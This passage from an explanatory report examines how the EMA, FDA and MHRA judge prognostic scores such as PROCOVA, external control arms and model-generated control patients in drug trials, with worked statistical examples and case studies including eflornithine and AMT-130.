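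Unlearn's safeguard is a deflation factor, λ. The planner multiplies the estimated R by λ and calculates the sample size from the result. A second factor, γ, inflates the outcome's standard deviation, an adjustment that planners of any trial may want to make. In its re-analysis of the DHA trial, Unlearn set λ at 0.9 and γ at 1. The committee remarked that the company had given no clear rationale for the 0.9.

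Unlearn answered the EMA's first list of issues with rules of thumb for choosing λ. It can be close to 1 after extensive validation on external datasets. If the developers built and validated the model on the same data, λ should be much lower, for example 0.5, or the sponsor may decide not to use the method at all. Suppose the model for the example trial has an estimated R of 0.5, but the true value is 0.3. Without adjustment, the trial needs 350 patients for 80% power.

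| λ | R used for planning | Patients enrolled | Power if the true R is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.50 | 262 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 271 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 280 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 328 | 81% |

The type I error rate stays at 5% in every row, but overestimating R raises the chance of missing a drug that works. A λ of 0.9 protects against only a small shortfall in R. To keep 80% power when R falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the planner would have needed a λ of 0.6.

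In its second list of issues, the EMA asked for practical instructions. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) came with a handbook for trial statisticians, which the EMA published alongside the opinion. In the handbook, the statistician's first step is to confirm, rather than train, a model, by checking that it predicts well in patients who were not in its training data and who meet the new trial's main entry criteria. If the trial will enrol people over 65 with severe disease, the validation data should not include younger or milder cases. Without such data, Unlearn recommends against using PROCOVA, a stricter rule than the λ of 0.5 it had suggested earlier.

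The handbook sets λ at about 0.95 if two or more matching datasets confirm the correlation, and at about 0.90 if only one does. The planner uses a lower λ if R in the validation data is less than 90% of its value in the training data. Further sensitivity analyses lower λ by about 0.05 for each of several problems: a new standard treatment, important baseline data that will often be missing, or a score input that predicts response to the drug itself.

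These values look high compared with Unlearn's own demonstration. In the DHA trial, the variance reductions of about 7% and 14% imply correlations of roughly 0.26 for the random forest and 0.38 for the deep-learning model, whereas the historical estimates were 0.36 and 0.43. The right λ would therefore have been about 0.7 for the random forest and slightly under 0.9 for the deep-learning model. One trial cannot settle what λ should be, but the handbook's value for a single validation dataset would have been too high for the random forest and barely low enough for the deep-learning model.

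Chance also affects the estimate of R. Unlearn calculated it from 345 patients, and with that many, an observed correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.51. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.39, well above the bottom of the interval. Junfeng Wang of Utrecht University objected in the public consultation that the procedure used only the point estimate and ignored the size of the validation dataset. Wang also proposed capping R at 0.6 or even 0.4, so that no trial would become too small. In *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), the EMA agreed that the size of the dataset matters, but it would not prescribe a number and did not amend the company's text.

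The committee considered recalculating the power under a range of assumptions more informative than relying on λ and γ, and it warned sponsors against treating the two factors as covering every uncertainty.

Sponsors must also show that the score will do better than ordinary covariates. The handbook gives the extra saving in sample size as 1 − (1 − B²)/(1 − A²), where A is the correlation of the ordinary covariates with the outcome and B is the score's correlation after the discount. In the historical data for the DHA project, the best single baseline measurement had a correlation of 0.39 and the random forest's score had a correlation of 0.44. Without a discount, the example trial would need about 15 fewer patients with the score than with that measurement. With λ at 0.9, B falls to 0.396 and the difference shrinks to two patients. A statistician who followed the handbook would probably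 choose the plain ANCOVA.

### Other reasons to enrol patients

A trial usually has to do more than test one outcome. The committee ruled on three matters that limit how much a sponsor can reduce a trial's size, however accurate the score is.

In trials with co-primary endpoints, the drug must show a benefit on each of two or more outcomes. Unlearn proposed calculating the sample size separately for each outcome and using the largest. The committee rejected this as a general rule because each calculation gives the power for only one outcome, while the trial must succeed on all of them. If a trial has 80% power for each of two outcomes with independent results, it has a 64% chance of succeeding on both. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 89% power for each. Outcomes in the same disease are usually positively correlated, which makes the shortfall smaller, but the planner still has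 to calculate the joint probability.

The trial must also treat enough people to reveal the drug's harms, which the EMA calls a sufficient safety database. A score that predicts the main outcome doesn't reduce the number of patients needed for this. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 100, the 175 treated patients of the example trial give an 83% chance of seeing at least one case. If an R of 0.5 lets the sponsor cut both arms to 131, the chance falls to 73%. Removing patients only from the control arm keeps the chance at 83% but leaves fewer controls for comparing the rates of common side effects.

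Subgroups are a harder problem because the score may contain the variable that defines the subgroup. For example, a regulator may ask whether the drug works equally well in mild and severe disease when severity is one of the model's inputs. The regression with the score gives an unbiased estimate for the whole trial, but Unlearn acknowledged that it does not give one for a subgroup. Under the handbook, the statistician therefore runs a separate regression within each subgroup. If the sponsor expects the drug to work better in one subgroup, it should also calculate the power for each subgroup.

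A similar overlap arises when sponsors stratify the randomisation, which means balancing the arms on a few strong predictors such as disease stage. The committee noted that planners would normally stratify on anything as predictive as Unlearn's scores. Stratifying on a score made from many variables is impractical, so sponsors following the handbook stratify on a few of the strongest individual factors and include those factors in the regression alongside the score. The regression then includes some information twice, which can make the estimated coefficients less precise. The committee said that nobody fully understands the effect of this overlap and suggested that sponsors could explore leaving the stratification factors out of the score.

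### Objections in the public consultation

Nine companies, associations and individuals commented on the draft. Pfizer welcomed the method, and Roche asked the agency to extend its statement to similar products. Others were concerned about what the EMA seemed to be endorsing. A subcommittee of the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics wrote that the text "reads like marketing", and several commenters could not tell whose views it presented. The EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) had opened with Unlearn's executive summary. The final version puts the committee's conclusions first and marks which parts Unlearn wrote.

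The drug company MSD argued that a machine-learning score could not realistically add precision, because by phase 3 a sponsor already adjusts for the baseline value of the outcome and the known prognostic factors, and the score is built largely from the same variables. The EMA answered that a sponsor has to justify an advantage over ordinary ANCOVA before using the method. MSD also worried that sponsors might pick the most favourable of several scores. The EMA answered that a sponsor must fix the score before the trial's analysis.

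Novartis asked how fixing the score in advance would work in practice. A protocol can list variables such as age and baseline severity, but a complex model may be impossible to describe in text. In that case, an outsider can't check that the sponsor fixed the model beforehand or repeat the analysis. The EMA agreed that explainability needs attention but changed nothing in response. The opinion requires sponsors to fix the score in advance but includes no procedure for proving that they did.

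The EMA did change the opinion in response to another comment from Novartis, adding the word "randomised" to the qualification statement. The draft statement covered phase 2 and phase 3 trials generally, and Novartis pointed out that some of those have a single arm or assign treatment without randomisation. In such trials, the score can be associated with who got the drug, which can bias the ANCOVA.

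EuropaBio, a biotechnology trade association, complained that Unlearn listed model building as part of PROCOVA but also said PROCOVA was independent of model building. The agency replied that all three steps are part of the procedure.

The most fundamental criticism came from Kelly Van Lancker of Johns Hopkins University and Stijn Vansteelandt of Ghent University, who recommended against PROCOVA "despite its validity". They preferred methods the FDA had recommended in its draft guidance on covariates, which learn the relationship between baseline data and outcome from the trial's own patients. Those methods also work for yes-or-no outcomes and survival times, and stay efficient when the drug's effect varies between patients. According to statistical theory, historical controls cannot improve on them in large trials without untestable assumptions, even if the historical dataset is larger than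 the trial.

They also found a gap in Unlearn's simulations. The scenario with unrepresentative historical patients changed the mix of patients but not how their characteristics related to their outcomes. A new standard treatment would change that relationship, which would affect the score's accuracy and the trial's power.

The EMA replied that a lack of evidence for a gain from historical data is no reason to advise against using it. It agreed that a direct comparison would be valuable, but neither side had one. The theoretical argument applies to large trials, and Van Lancker and Vansteelandt conceded that historical data could bring a small benefit in finite ones. Shao and colleagues later re-analysed 50 trials and found that estimators that learned from the trial's own patients were no more precise than plain ANCOVA, which also weakens the case for Van Lancker and Vansteelandt's alternative.

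### The FDA's letter

Unlearn had also sent the FDA a letter of intent for ISTAND, then a pilot programme, but the FDA did not accept it. In its reply, which Fisher (2024) reproduced in *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology*, the FDA wrote that PROCOVA is in principle a special case of ANCOVA and does not appear to deviate from the agency's existing guidance. A sponsor may adjust for a covariate that comes from independent external data if it specifies the covariate in advance. The FDA advised anyone who wants to use the method to consult the division that reviews the drug.

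The two agencies accepted the analysis for the same reason, but only the EMA issued a qualification, because the FDA saw nothing that needed qualifying. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because a sponsor in Europe also has to justify its own model and sample size for each trial.

The FDA's guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, finalised in May 2023, covers the method. It lets sponsors use earlier studies to choose the covariates or to combine them into a prognostic index. PROCOVA does the latter with a larger dataset and a more flexible model. Sponsors must specify the analysis before anyone unblinds the comparative data. An unadjusted primary analysis remains acceptable.

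For continuous outcomes, the FDA considers linear regression valid even when the true relationship is not linear. Unlike the EMA, it allows the regression to include interactions between treatment and covariates, as long as the primary result is still the average effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, where adjustment can change what the analysis estimates, it describes ways to convert the adjusted model's predictions into an average effect for the whole population. It advises sponsors to consult the agency if they want to adjust for many covariates relative to the number of patients. Using a single prognostic score avoids this problem.

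The FDA's letter was more cautious about smaller trials than the EMA's opinion was. The FDA noted that a score "may or may not" give a more precise estimate than traditional ANCOVA, depending on how well it predicts in the intended population. The agency also warned that a power calculation may be optimistic if the correlation in the external data differs from that in the trial. Ignoring the adjustment when calculating the sample size will often be conservative, and the FDA called this "usually a good practice".

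In the example trial, the FDA's preferred practice means enrolling all 350 patients. Power rises to 90% if R is 0.5 and stays at 80% if the score has no predictive value. A sponsor that enrolled only 262 patients, assuming an R of 0.5, would have 68% power in that case. The FDA's approach protects against a bad forecast but gives up the smaller control arm, which is vendors' main selling point. The letter does not forbid the smaller trial, and the guidance allows sponsors to base the sample size on either kind of analysis.

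### What the companies announced

Unlearn's 2022 press release on the EMA opinion quotes the committee as saying that the procedures "could enable increases in power and/or decreases in sample size". The committee wrote this in its answer to the last of Unlearn's six questions, where it began with "In principle" and tied the statement to a model derived from independent data. The corresponding sentence in the formal qualification statement mentions only gains in power or precision. A later sentence covers smaller samples and the conditions on them.

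The release also describes the opinion as a regulatory framework for TwinRCT, Unlearn's commercial product, but the committee's statement and conclusion mention neither TwinRCT nor digital twins. The release puts the reduction in the control arm at up to 35%. The demonstration in the EMA's file made both arms smaller, so it cut the placebo group by only 16%, from 164 patients to 137.

According to the release, this was the first time a regulator had formally supported a machine-learning method for reducing the size of pivotal trials. Unlearn used machine learning, but the opinion applies equally to a score from a simple linear model. The EMA seems not to count PROCOVA as artificial intelligence. In 2025 it announced its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method, which was for AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists grade liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease.

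The AIM-NASH opinion shows what the EMA asks for to qualify a model. The tool was trained on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies. The evidence showed that its readings, verified by one expert pathologist, varied less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. The EMA qualified a locked version, and major changes may require a new qualification. AIM-NASH helps measure the disease, so its errors can directly affect a trial's results.

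Unlearn's account of the FDA's reply is easier to check because it prints the letter in full. Fisher introduces the letter by saying that the FDA agrees with the EMA. They do agree on one point, that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA. The introduction also describes how adjustment lets sponsors assign fewer participants to the control group, but it omits the FDA's warning about optimistic power calculations and the agency's doubt that the score would beat ordinary covariates.

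### Pathology images and pivotal trials

The French-American company Owkin instead asked the EMA about two specific models, MesoNet and HCCnet. Both use deep learning on digital images of tumour slides to predict how long patients will survive. MesoNet is for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and HCCnet is for liver cancer after surgery. Owkin proposed adjusting for the predictions in randomised trials. The EMA recorded the request as a procedure for a qualification opinion (Ehmann, 2023, *Qualification of novel methodologies*). The agency raised issues about the models' development, performance and validation, the definition of the training and validation datasets, and the simulations.

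Owkin (2023) announced that the outcome was a letter of support instead of a qualification, and its press release called the letter an "endorsement". The EMA considered it plausible that there was a strong biological rationale, but noted that the evidence was limited compared with that for traditional ways of classifying tumours and that technical differences between slides might bias the models. In Owkin's simulations, adding the predictions to the usual covariates reduced the number of patients needed by more than 10%. The EMA pointed out that these simulations assumed proportional hazards, meaning the drug changes the risk of death by the same factor throughout the trial. It encouraged Owkin to use the models in future trials and validate them prospectively.

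Owkin's request was harder to grant than Unlearn's for two reasons. The outcome was survival, and the argument the committee accepted for continuous outcomes does not apply to it. Owkin also asked about particular models, which gave the EMA reason to examine the evidence for them, while Unlearn asked about a regression that works with any model.

Simple scores have precedents. In the consultation, Novartis cited the LIFE trial of the blood-pressure drug losartan, published in 2002, which adjusted for the Framingham score, and Roche cited an index commonly used in lymphoma trials. Machine-learned scores have no comparable record. In their announcements, Unlearn and Owkin name no approved drug whose pivotal trial relied on one of their scores in its primary analysis. At a 2025 workshop of the EFSPI, a federation of industry statisticians, Ratitch and Farjat were still asking regulators about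 the pros and cons of prognostic scores and whether a pivotal trial could combine one with TMLE in its primary analysis.

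## Control patients taken from outside the trial

Unlike a prognostic score, an external control arm replaces or supplements a trial's own control patients with real patients from outside the trial. Regulators have judged external control arms for decades, and their rules and decisions are the best available guide to how they would treat model-generated control patients.

### What exchangeability requires

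Let S = 1 for a patient in a single-arm trial, where everyone takes the drug, and S = 0 for an outside patient on the control treatment. X stands for the variables that somebody measured in both groups before treatment. Exchangeability is the assumption that

E[Y(0) | X, S = 1] = E[Y(0) | X, S = 0]

for every value of X that occurs in the trial, so that similar patients would fare alike on the control treatment inside the trial and outside it. If this holds, the analyst can average the outside patients' outcomes over the trial's own mix of X and use the result as the missing control average.

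If the equation does not hold, the bias in the estimated effect is the difference between its two sides, averaged over the trial's patients. Nobody can observe the left side, and a larger registry only makes the estimate of the right side more precise.

### What matching and weighting do

Suppose 100 patients, 80 with severe disease and 20 with mild disease, take a drug for a year and lose an average of 4 points on a clinical score. A registry holds 400 untreated patients, 100 severe and 300 mild. Its severe patients lose 8 points a year and its mild ones lose 3. At those rates, the trial's patients would have lost an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 points without the drug, so the drug's effect is 3 points. The registry's plain average is a loss of only 4.25 points because most of its patients are mild, and comparing the trial with that average would make the drug seem to do almost nothing.

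Matching corrects for this by choosing, for each trial patient, one or more registry patients with the same severity. Exact matches become hard to find when there are many variables, so analysts usually match on the propensity score, e(X) = P(S = 1 | X), the probability that a patient with baseline data X belongs to the trial rather than the registry. If exchangeability holds given all of X, it also holds given e(X) alone.

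Weighting keeps every registry patient but counts each one e/(1 − e) times. In the example, e is 80/180 for severe patients and 20/320 for mild ones, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.067. The weighted registry then has 80 severe and 20 mild patients, and its average loss is 7 points. Because the weights are uneven, the 400 registry patients give an estimate only about as precise as 153 equally weighted patients would.

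Now suppose a gene variant speeds up the disease by 4 points a year, and nobody recorded who carries it. At both levels of severity, half of the registry patients have the variant but only a quarter of the trial patients do. After weighting, the registry patients still lose 7 points, but the trial patients would have lost only 6 without the drug. The estimated effect is therefore 3 points, although the true effect is 2. The bias is the variant's effect multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the two groups, 4 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 1 point.

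This is unmeasured confounding, and the analyst would have no warning of it, because a table of baseline characteristics includes only recorded variables and would show perfect balance after weighting. Weighting on severity would correct for the variant only to the extent that carriers tend to have more severe disease. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) notes that important prognostic factors may be unknown, and that others, such as smoking history, may be missing for some patients or measured differently in the two groups. The MHRA (2025), the UK's medicines regulator, concluded in a draft guideline that the results of externally controlled trials "will need to be very convincing", especially where a randomised trial would be possible.

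### Other ways the comparison fails

Because of how patients are selected, those in a trial can differ from outside controls even when their medical records look similar. People who enter trials tend to be well enough to travel and live within reach of a specialist centre. The FDA also mentions insurance coverage, health-seeking behaviour and access to intensive care, which affect outcomes and seldom appear in a dataset. Sponsors can apply a trial's entry criteria to hospital records only if the records contain the necessary test results.

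A sponsor that already knows its trial's result could also look through several registries and choose the one whose patients did worst. The FDA therefore wants the protocol to list every data source the sponsor accessed, with reasons for using or rejecting each, and it recommends audit trails that show who analysed what. The MHRA would ask a sponsor that finds its controls after the trial to show that the results did not drive the choice.

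Care and diagnosis both change over time. The FDA gives the example of a genetic disorder that doctors once recognised by its symptoms and now find earlier with a genetic test. If the test detects the disease five years before the first symptom, patients in a new trial will live five years longer after diagnosis than the historical controls, even if the drug has no effect. The agency considers such differences difficult to correct by statistical analysis alone.

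Differences in how outcomes are assessed can bias the comparison for or against the drug. Cancer trials schedule scans at fixed intervals, and doctors record that a tumour has grown only when a scan shows it. If trial patients are scanned every 8 weeks and patients in ordinary care every 16, growth is recorded about 4 weeks late on average in the trial and 8 weeks late outside it. The outside patients therefore seem to stay stable for longer, which makes the drug look less effective. Subjective outcomes more often favour the drug, because patients and clinicians know who received it. Both agencies prefer outcomes that do not depend on judgement, and the FDA advises sponsors, where possible, to have the outside data reviewed again by assessors who don't know which treatment each patient received.

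The start of follow-up, which the agencies call the index date or time zero, causes a less obvious error. Suppose follow-up begins when an earlier cancer treatment fails, and patients start the new drug two months later. Everyone in the treated group must have survived those two months, which epidemiologists call immortal time, but the control group includes people who died during them. If the risk of death is constant and median survival is 6 months, about a fifth of patients die in the first two months. Median survival from the index date is then 6 months among the controls and 8 months among the treated patients, even if the drug has no effect.

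A clear event such as a heart attack or stroke gives both groups the same starting point, or index date, if treatment follows at once. Heart failure that worsens gradually provides no such shared date, and the FDA accepts that a suitable one may be impossible to find. Another difficulty is that registry patients who have had several lines of treatment may meet the definition of the index date more than once.

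### The agencies' rules

The FDA published its guidance as a draft in February 2023 and does not appear to have finalised it. Under US regulations, an externally controlled trial can count as one of the adequate and well-controlled studies that approval requires, and the FDA decides case by case whether one does. The agency writes that in many situations such a trial has little chance of credibly demonstrating a drug's effectiveness, and that the sponsor should then choose another design "regardless of the prevalence of disease".

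The draft is more favourable to external controls when the effect is large, the outcome is well characterised and the disease does not improve without treatment. For example, tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so the FDA often accepts the share of patients whose tumours shrink as evidence from a trial with no control arm. The FDA regards external controls as unsuitable for a disease whose course is poorly understood or variable. It also advises against using them to show that a drug is no worse than an existing one, and says sponsors should finalise the protocol, including the choice of controls and the analysis, before the trial starts.

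The FDA has since been more encouraging in one field, cell and gene therapy. Its guidance for developers supported externally controlled trials "rather than or in addition to" enrolling a control arm in the same study, according to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls*.

Europe has no equivalent text yet. The EMA's *Establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials submitted as pivotal evidence* describes randomised controlled evidence as the expected standard and requires sponsors to justify any departure. After comments from 45 stakeholders, the agency removed external controls from the scope of that paper. It held a workshop on them in November 2025, and in May 2026 its committee adopted the *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), which acknowledges that specific European guidance is lacking. A draft of the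 reflection paper is planned to go to the committee in the last quarter of 2026, with adoption by the second quarter of 2027.

The EMA's planned paper will define "external control", which has no standard definition, along with "synthetic data" and "digital twins". It will also distinguish comparisons that a sponsor planned in advance from those it made when it already knew the results. The EMA is leaving hybrid control arms to other documents.

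On December 8, 2026, the MHRA issued its final guideline on real-world data, meaning data collected outside clinical studies, such as registries and health records. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Favors In-Trial Controls in Real-World Data Trials* reports that the agency still prefers a fully powered randomised trial where one is feasible. If a sponsor adds outside data, the MHRA prefers keeping a control group inside the trial to relying on an external control arm alone.

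The 2025 draft explains the reasoning for this order. If a trial has even a small randomised control arm, the sponsor can compare those controls with the outside patients. If the two groups' results are very different, adding the outside patients will be hard to justify. Similar results give some reassurance, but a comparison using 100 internal controls, as in the hybrid version of the example trial, would usually miss a 1-point difference.

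In the draft, the MHRA did not rule out any use of external controls, but considered them more acceptable where a randomised trial would be unethical, infeasible or very slow, or where the expected effect is too large for bias to explain. Its ideal case is a rare disease with a good registry that is still following patients on current care, an objective outcome that the registry records consistently, and a trial that the sponsor designed around the registry's methods. Sponsors can strengthen the evidence by repeating the comparison with two or more separate control groups, if they specify this in advance and control the type I error rate.

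A confidence interval from an external comparison accounts for chance but not for bias, so the MHRA warned in the draft that a statistically significant result alone may not provide confidence in an effect. Adding an external control arm after the sponsor has analysed the trial can inflate the type I error rate, because it gives the sponsor a second chance to find a benefit. The draft did not cover simulated patients.

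### Four decisions

The FDA's approval of eflornithine shows that an external control arm can support approval under good conditions. The drug is for children and adults with high-risk neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, whose disease has responded to earlier treatment. The pivotal trial had a single arm, and the comparison group came from an earlier randomised trial of an immunotherapy. The main analysis used propensity scores to match 90 treated patients with 270 controls. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the two groups, was 0.48 for relapse, progression, a second cancer or death (95% interval 0.27 to 0.85) and 0.32 for death alone (0.15 to 0.70).

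The FDA had concerns about the design and asked how much the result depended on analytical choices. Across other subgroups and statistical methods, the first hazard ratio ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. An advisory committee voted 14 to 6 that the evidence was sufficient, and the agency approved the drug in December 2023. The control patients had been in a trial themselves, so investigators had followed them under a protocol. An unmeasured confounder would have had to double or nearly double the rate of relapse or death to produce the result by itself.

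The external comparison had a supporting role for omaveloxolone, a drug for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease that gradually destroys coordination. In a randomised trial, patients on the drug scored 2.4 points better than patients on placebo after 48 weeks on a neurological rating scale (p = 0.014). The company then matched 136 patients who had continued on the drug with 136 from a study of the disease's natural course. Over three years, the treated patients worsened by 3.6 points less. The FDA approved omaveloxolone in February 2023, and the drug's label presents the matched comparison as exploratory and open to confounding. Because patients in both groups knew whether they were taking the drug, a difference of that size on a rating scale would have been weak evidence without the randomised result.

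Karyopharm developed selinexor to treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma. In 2019 it compared survival in its single-arm trial with survival in patients from a database of electronic health records. FDA reviewers found that the groups were not comparable. They also found that the choice of index date, from which survival is counted, had given the trial patients immortal time, a period in which they could not have died. The agency set the comparison aside and granted accelerated approval because the cancer had responded in about a quarter of the trial's patients. That result could be interpreted without a control arm because myeloma very rarely shrinks without treatment.

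The remaining case, the gene therapy AMT-130, is undecided. Surgeons deliver it directly into the brain to treat Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) describes how the developer, uniQure, compared patients from two early trials with a propensity-matched control group from Enroll-HD, a registry of people with the disease.

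The FDA has changed its position on this comparison more than once. In late 2024 it agreed that the comparison could support an application. In November 2025 uniQure reported that the agency no longer considered it adequate. According to Boggs in *Flexibility restored?*, by June 2026 the FDA was again willing to accept the three-year data in an application for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval rests on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and the company has to confirm the benefit afterwards.

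Four weeks after news of the application, uniQure (2026) published results from longer follow-up. The main outcome was the cUHDRS, a composite rating of movement, thinking and daily function. Another was Total Functional Capacity (TFC), a rating of everyday abilities. The four-year analysis covered 12 of the 15 patients who had received the high dose.

| Analysis of high-dose patients | Slowing of decline, cUHDRS | Slowing of decline, TFC |
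|---|---|---|
| 36 months, all 15 patients | 80% (p = 0.005) | 67% (p = 0.011) |
| 48 months, updated external controls | 44% (p = 0.144) | 61% (p = 0.008) |
| 48 months, earlier external controls | 54% (p = 0.041) | 68% (p = 0.001) |

The two lower rows differ in their control patients. "Slowing" is the percentage by which treated patients declined less than controls, so it depends on the controls as much as on the drug. If the treated patients' decline was the same in both analyses, the updated controls must have declined about 18% less than the earlier ones, since 0.46/0.56 = 0.82. The TFC figures give the same ratio. The change in controls moved the p-value for the primary outcome from 0.041 to 0.144.

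uniQure attributes the weaker result to missing data and survivor bias in the updated controls. If the people who decline fastest stop attending registry visits, those who still have data at four years make the control group look healthier than it was. This is plausible. But the company put it forward after the planned analysis had missed significance, and its return to the earlier controls was, in its own description, post hoc. A sponsor whose updated controls had helped it would have had little reason to look for survivor bias.

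The FDA accepted the application on November 2, 2026 and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. Nexithon Technologies notes that the confirmatory trial has not yet enrolled a patient and that a senior FDA official had called the therapy a "failed product". uniQure has also applied in the UK, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, so the MHRA will have to assess much the same evidence under its own new guideline.

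AMT-130's reported effect at three years is larger than eflornithine's, but bias could more easily account for it. Relapse and death, the eflornithine outcomes, depend little on who assesses them, whereas the Huntington's scales depend on patients' effort and clinicians' opinions, and by four years everyone knows who had the treatment. Untreated Huntington's disease never improves, but it progresses at different speeds in different people, and in its draft the FDA treats this variation as a reason against an external control. The eflornithine result also held when the analysis was changed, while the four-year AMT-130 result did not hold when its controls were updated. The FDA agreed on a plan with uniQure in 2024 but no longer agreed a year later.

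### The case for wider use

Supporters of external controls point first to diseases in which a conventional trial may never happen. If only a few hundred people in the world have a condition, a sponsor may be unable to fill two arms. Patients with a fatal disease may refuse a placebo, particularly when the placebo for a gene therapy is sham brain surgery. The MHRA's draft allowed for both rare diseases and patient communities averse to randomisation. Some sponsors have already persuaded the FDA to let them drop a control arm. BioSpace reports that the agency let Praxis convert a sham-controlled trial of its epilepsy treatment elsunersen to a single-arm design that compares patients with their own baseline.

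Delay also harms patients. A randomised trial of a slow disease such as Huntington's takes years, and in that time patients lose abilities that no later approval will restore. On this view, a regulator that insists on randomisation is also making an error, because patients who could have benefited go untreated.

External controls are most convincing when the effect is large, but a small randomised trial can also detect a large effect. The example trial needs 175 patients per arm to detect an effect of 3 points, but only about 16 per arm to detect an effect of 10 points. A sponsor that expects an effect too big for bias to explain could therefore usually show it by randomising about 32 patients. A sponsor that expects a modest effect needs a large randomised trial, but the agencies trust external controls least when the effect is modest.

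This leaves a small group of cases: diseases too rare to enrol even 32 patients, outcomes that take many years to appear, and treatments for which no acceptable placebo exists. Even in these cases, patients who refuse a 50% chance of placebo may accept a 25% chance, or a control arm that receives the drug after a year. These designs fit the MHRA's preference for a small internal control arm. Such an arm may be too small to prove that the drug works, but it would show if the outside patients were a very poor comparison.

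Approval also makes the missing evidence harder to collect. Once patients can get a drug by prescription, few have a reason to enter a trial in which they might not receive it. If the FDA approves AMT-130 in May 2027, uniQure will have to recruit patients for its confirmatory trial from people who could have the surgery anyway.

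## Control patients generated by a model

A generated control arm consists of artificial records from a model that learned from real control patients. Like an external control arm, it inherits any difference between those patients and the trial's patients. Generation also adds an error that external controls don't have. A model that learned from 100 patients can generate 1,000 records, and an ordinary statistical test treats all 1,000 as real patients, so it understates the uncertainty.

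### How a model produces a patient

Some artificial patients come from equations that describe how the body works, such as how quickly it clears a drug. Pasculli and colleagues call such data process-driven and note that regulators have accepted them for decades. Generated control arms usually rely on data-driven models, which reproduce patterns in patients' records without describing the biology.

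The developer starts with records of patients on the control treatment from earlier trials, registries or the trial's own control arm. Each record is a row with one patient's baseline data and outcome. The developer fits a generative model to these rows, adjusting its parameters until its output resembles them, and then fixes the parameters. The model can then produce any number of new rows. The statistician adds as many as the trial needs, labels them as controls and runs the usual test.

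Sequential trees build a patient one column at a time, as described in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024). If the columns are age, baseline score and score after a year, the program first draws an age from the ages in the data. A decision tree fitted to the real records then gives the likely baseline scores at that age, and the program draws one. Another tree uses the age and baseline score to give the likely scores after a year, and the program draws the outcome from these.

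A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into records, and the discriminator tries to distinguish those records from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart. CTGAN is a widely used GAN for tabular data.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also uses two networks. The encoder compresses each real record into a small region of a simpler space, and the decoder turns points in that space back into records. Decoding new points generates new patient records. The usual version for tabular data is TVAE.

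### Fidelity and validity

Developers usually judge generated records by fidelity, or how closely they resemble the training data. One common measure, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Utility means that the records serve their purpose, and researchers often test it by repeating an analysis on the generated records and comparing the result with the original. Privacy means that outsiders can't use the records to learn about a real patient.

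Inferential validity means that conclusions about patients in general have their stated error rates. For example, a 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) calls this inferential utility and observes that the deep-learning literature often omits it.

In synthetic data, privacy conflicts with fidelity to the source. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a dataset answers enough questions about its source accurately, an attacker can reconstruct the source. This risk matters most when a company wants to share its records. A sponsor that generates controls for its own trial usually already holds the training records, so validity is the bigger concern.

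High fidelity does not ensure validity, partly because fidelity scores are too coarse. If the generated patients in the example trial do 1 point worse on average than real ones, with the correct standard deviation of 10 points, the Hellinger distance is about 0.035. Most developers would call that excellent, but the 1-point error is a third of the effect the trial is designed to detect.

Fidelity scores also compare the generated records with the training patients, who are only a sample. Suppose that patients on the control treatment lose 7 points a year on average, but the 100 training patients happened to lose 8. Chance alone produces an error of 1 point or more in about a third of samples of this size. A generator that reproduced the training data perfectly would then produce patients who lose 8 points on average, and the extra point would be counted as a benefit of the drug. El Emam and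 colleagues therefore ask separately whether generated data reproduce the result from the real dataset and whether they support a correct conclusion about the population.

### How often a useless drug would appear to work

Suppose the example trial has 175 patients on a drug that has no effect, and a model supplies all the controls. If the generated patients do 1 point worse than real ones, a trial with 175 of them has a standard error of 1.07 points, and the 5% test gives a false positive about 15% of the time. With 1,000 generated patients, the standard error falls to 0.82 but the bias is still 1 point, so the false-positive rate rises to 23%.

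Now suppose the model has no systematic error but learned from only 100 patients. Let n be the number of training patients and m the number of generated ones. For a model that simply reproduces its training patients' distribution, the average outcome of the generated patients has the variance

σ²/m + σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With σ = 10, m = 1,000 and n = 100, this is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The ordinary test includes only the 0.1, because it treats the generated records as 1,000 independent patients. Adding the treated arm's variance of 0.57 gives a true standard error of 1.29 points, but the test uses 0.82. The result is a false positive about 21% of the time.

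| Generated controls | Model is 1 point off | Unbiased model trained on 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 24% |

If the generated patients do too badly, nearly all the false positives in the middle column favour the drug. False positives in the right-hand column favour the drug and the control equally often, so a sponsor cannot predict which of the two an error will favour.

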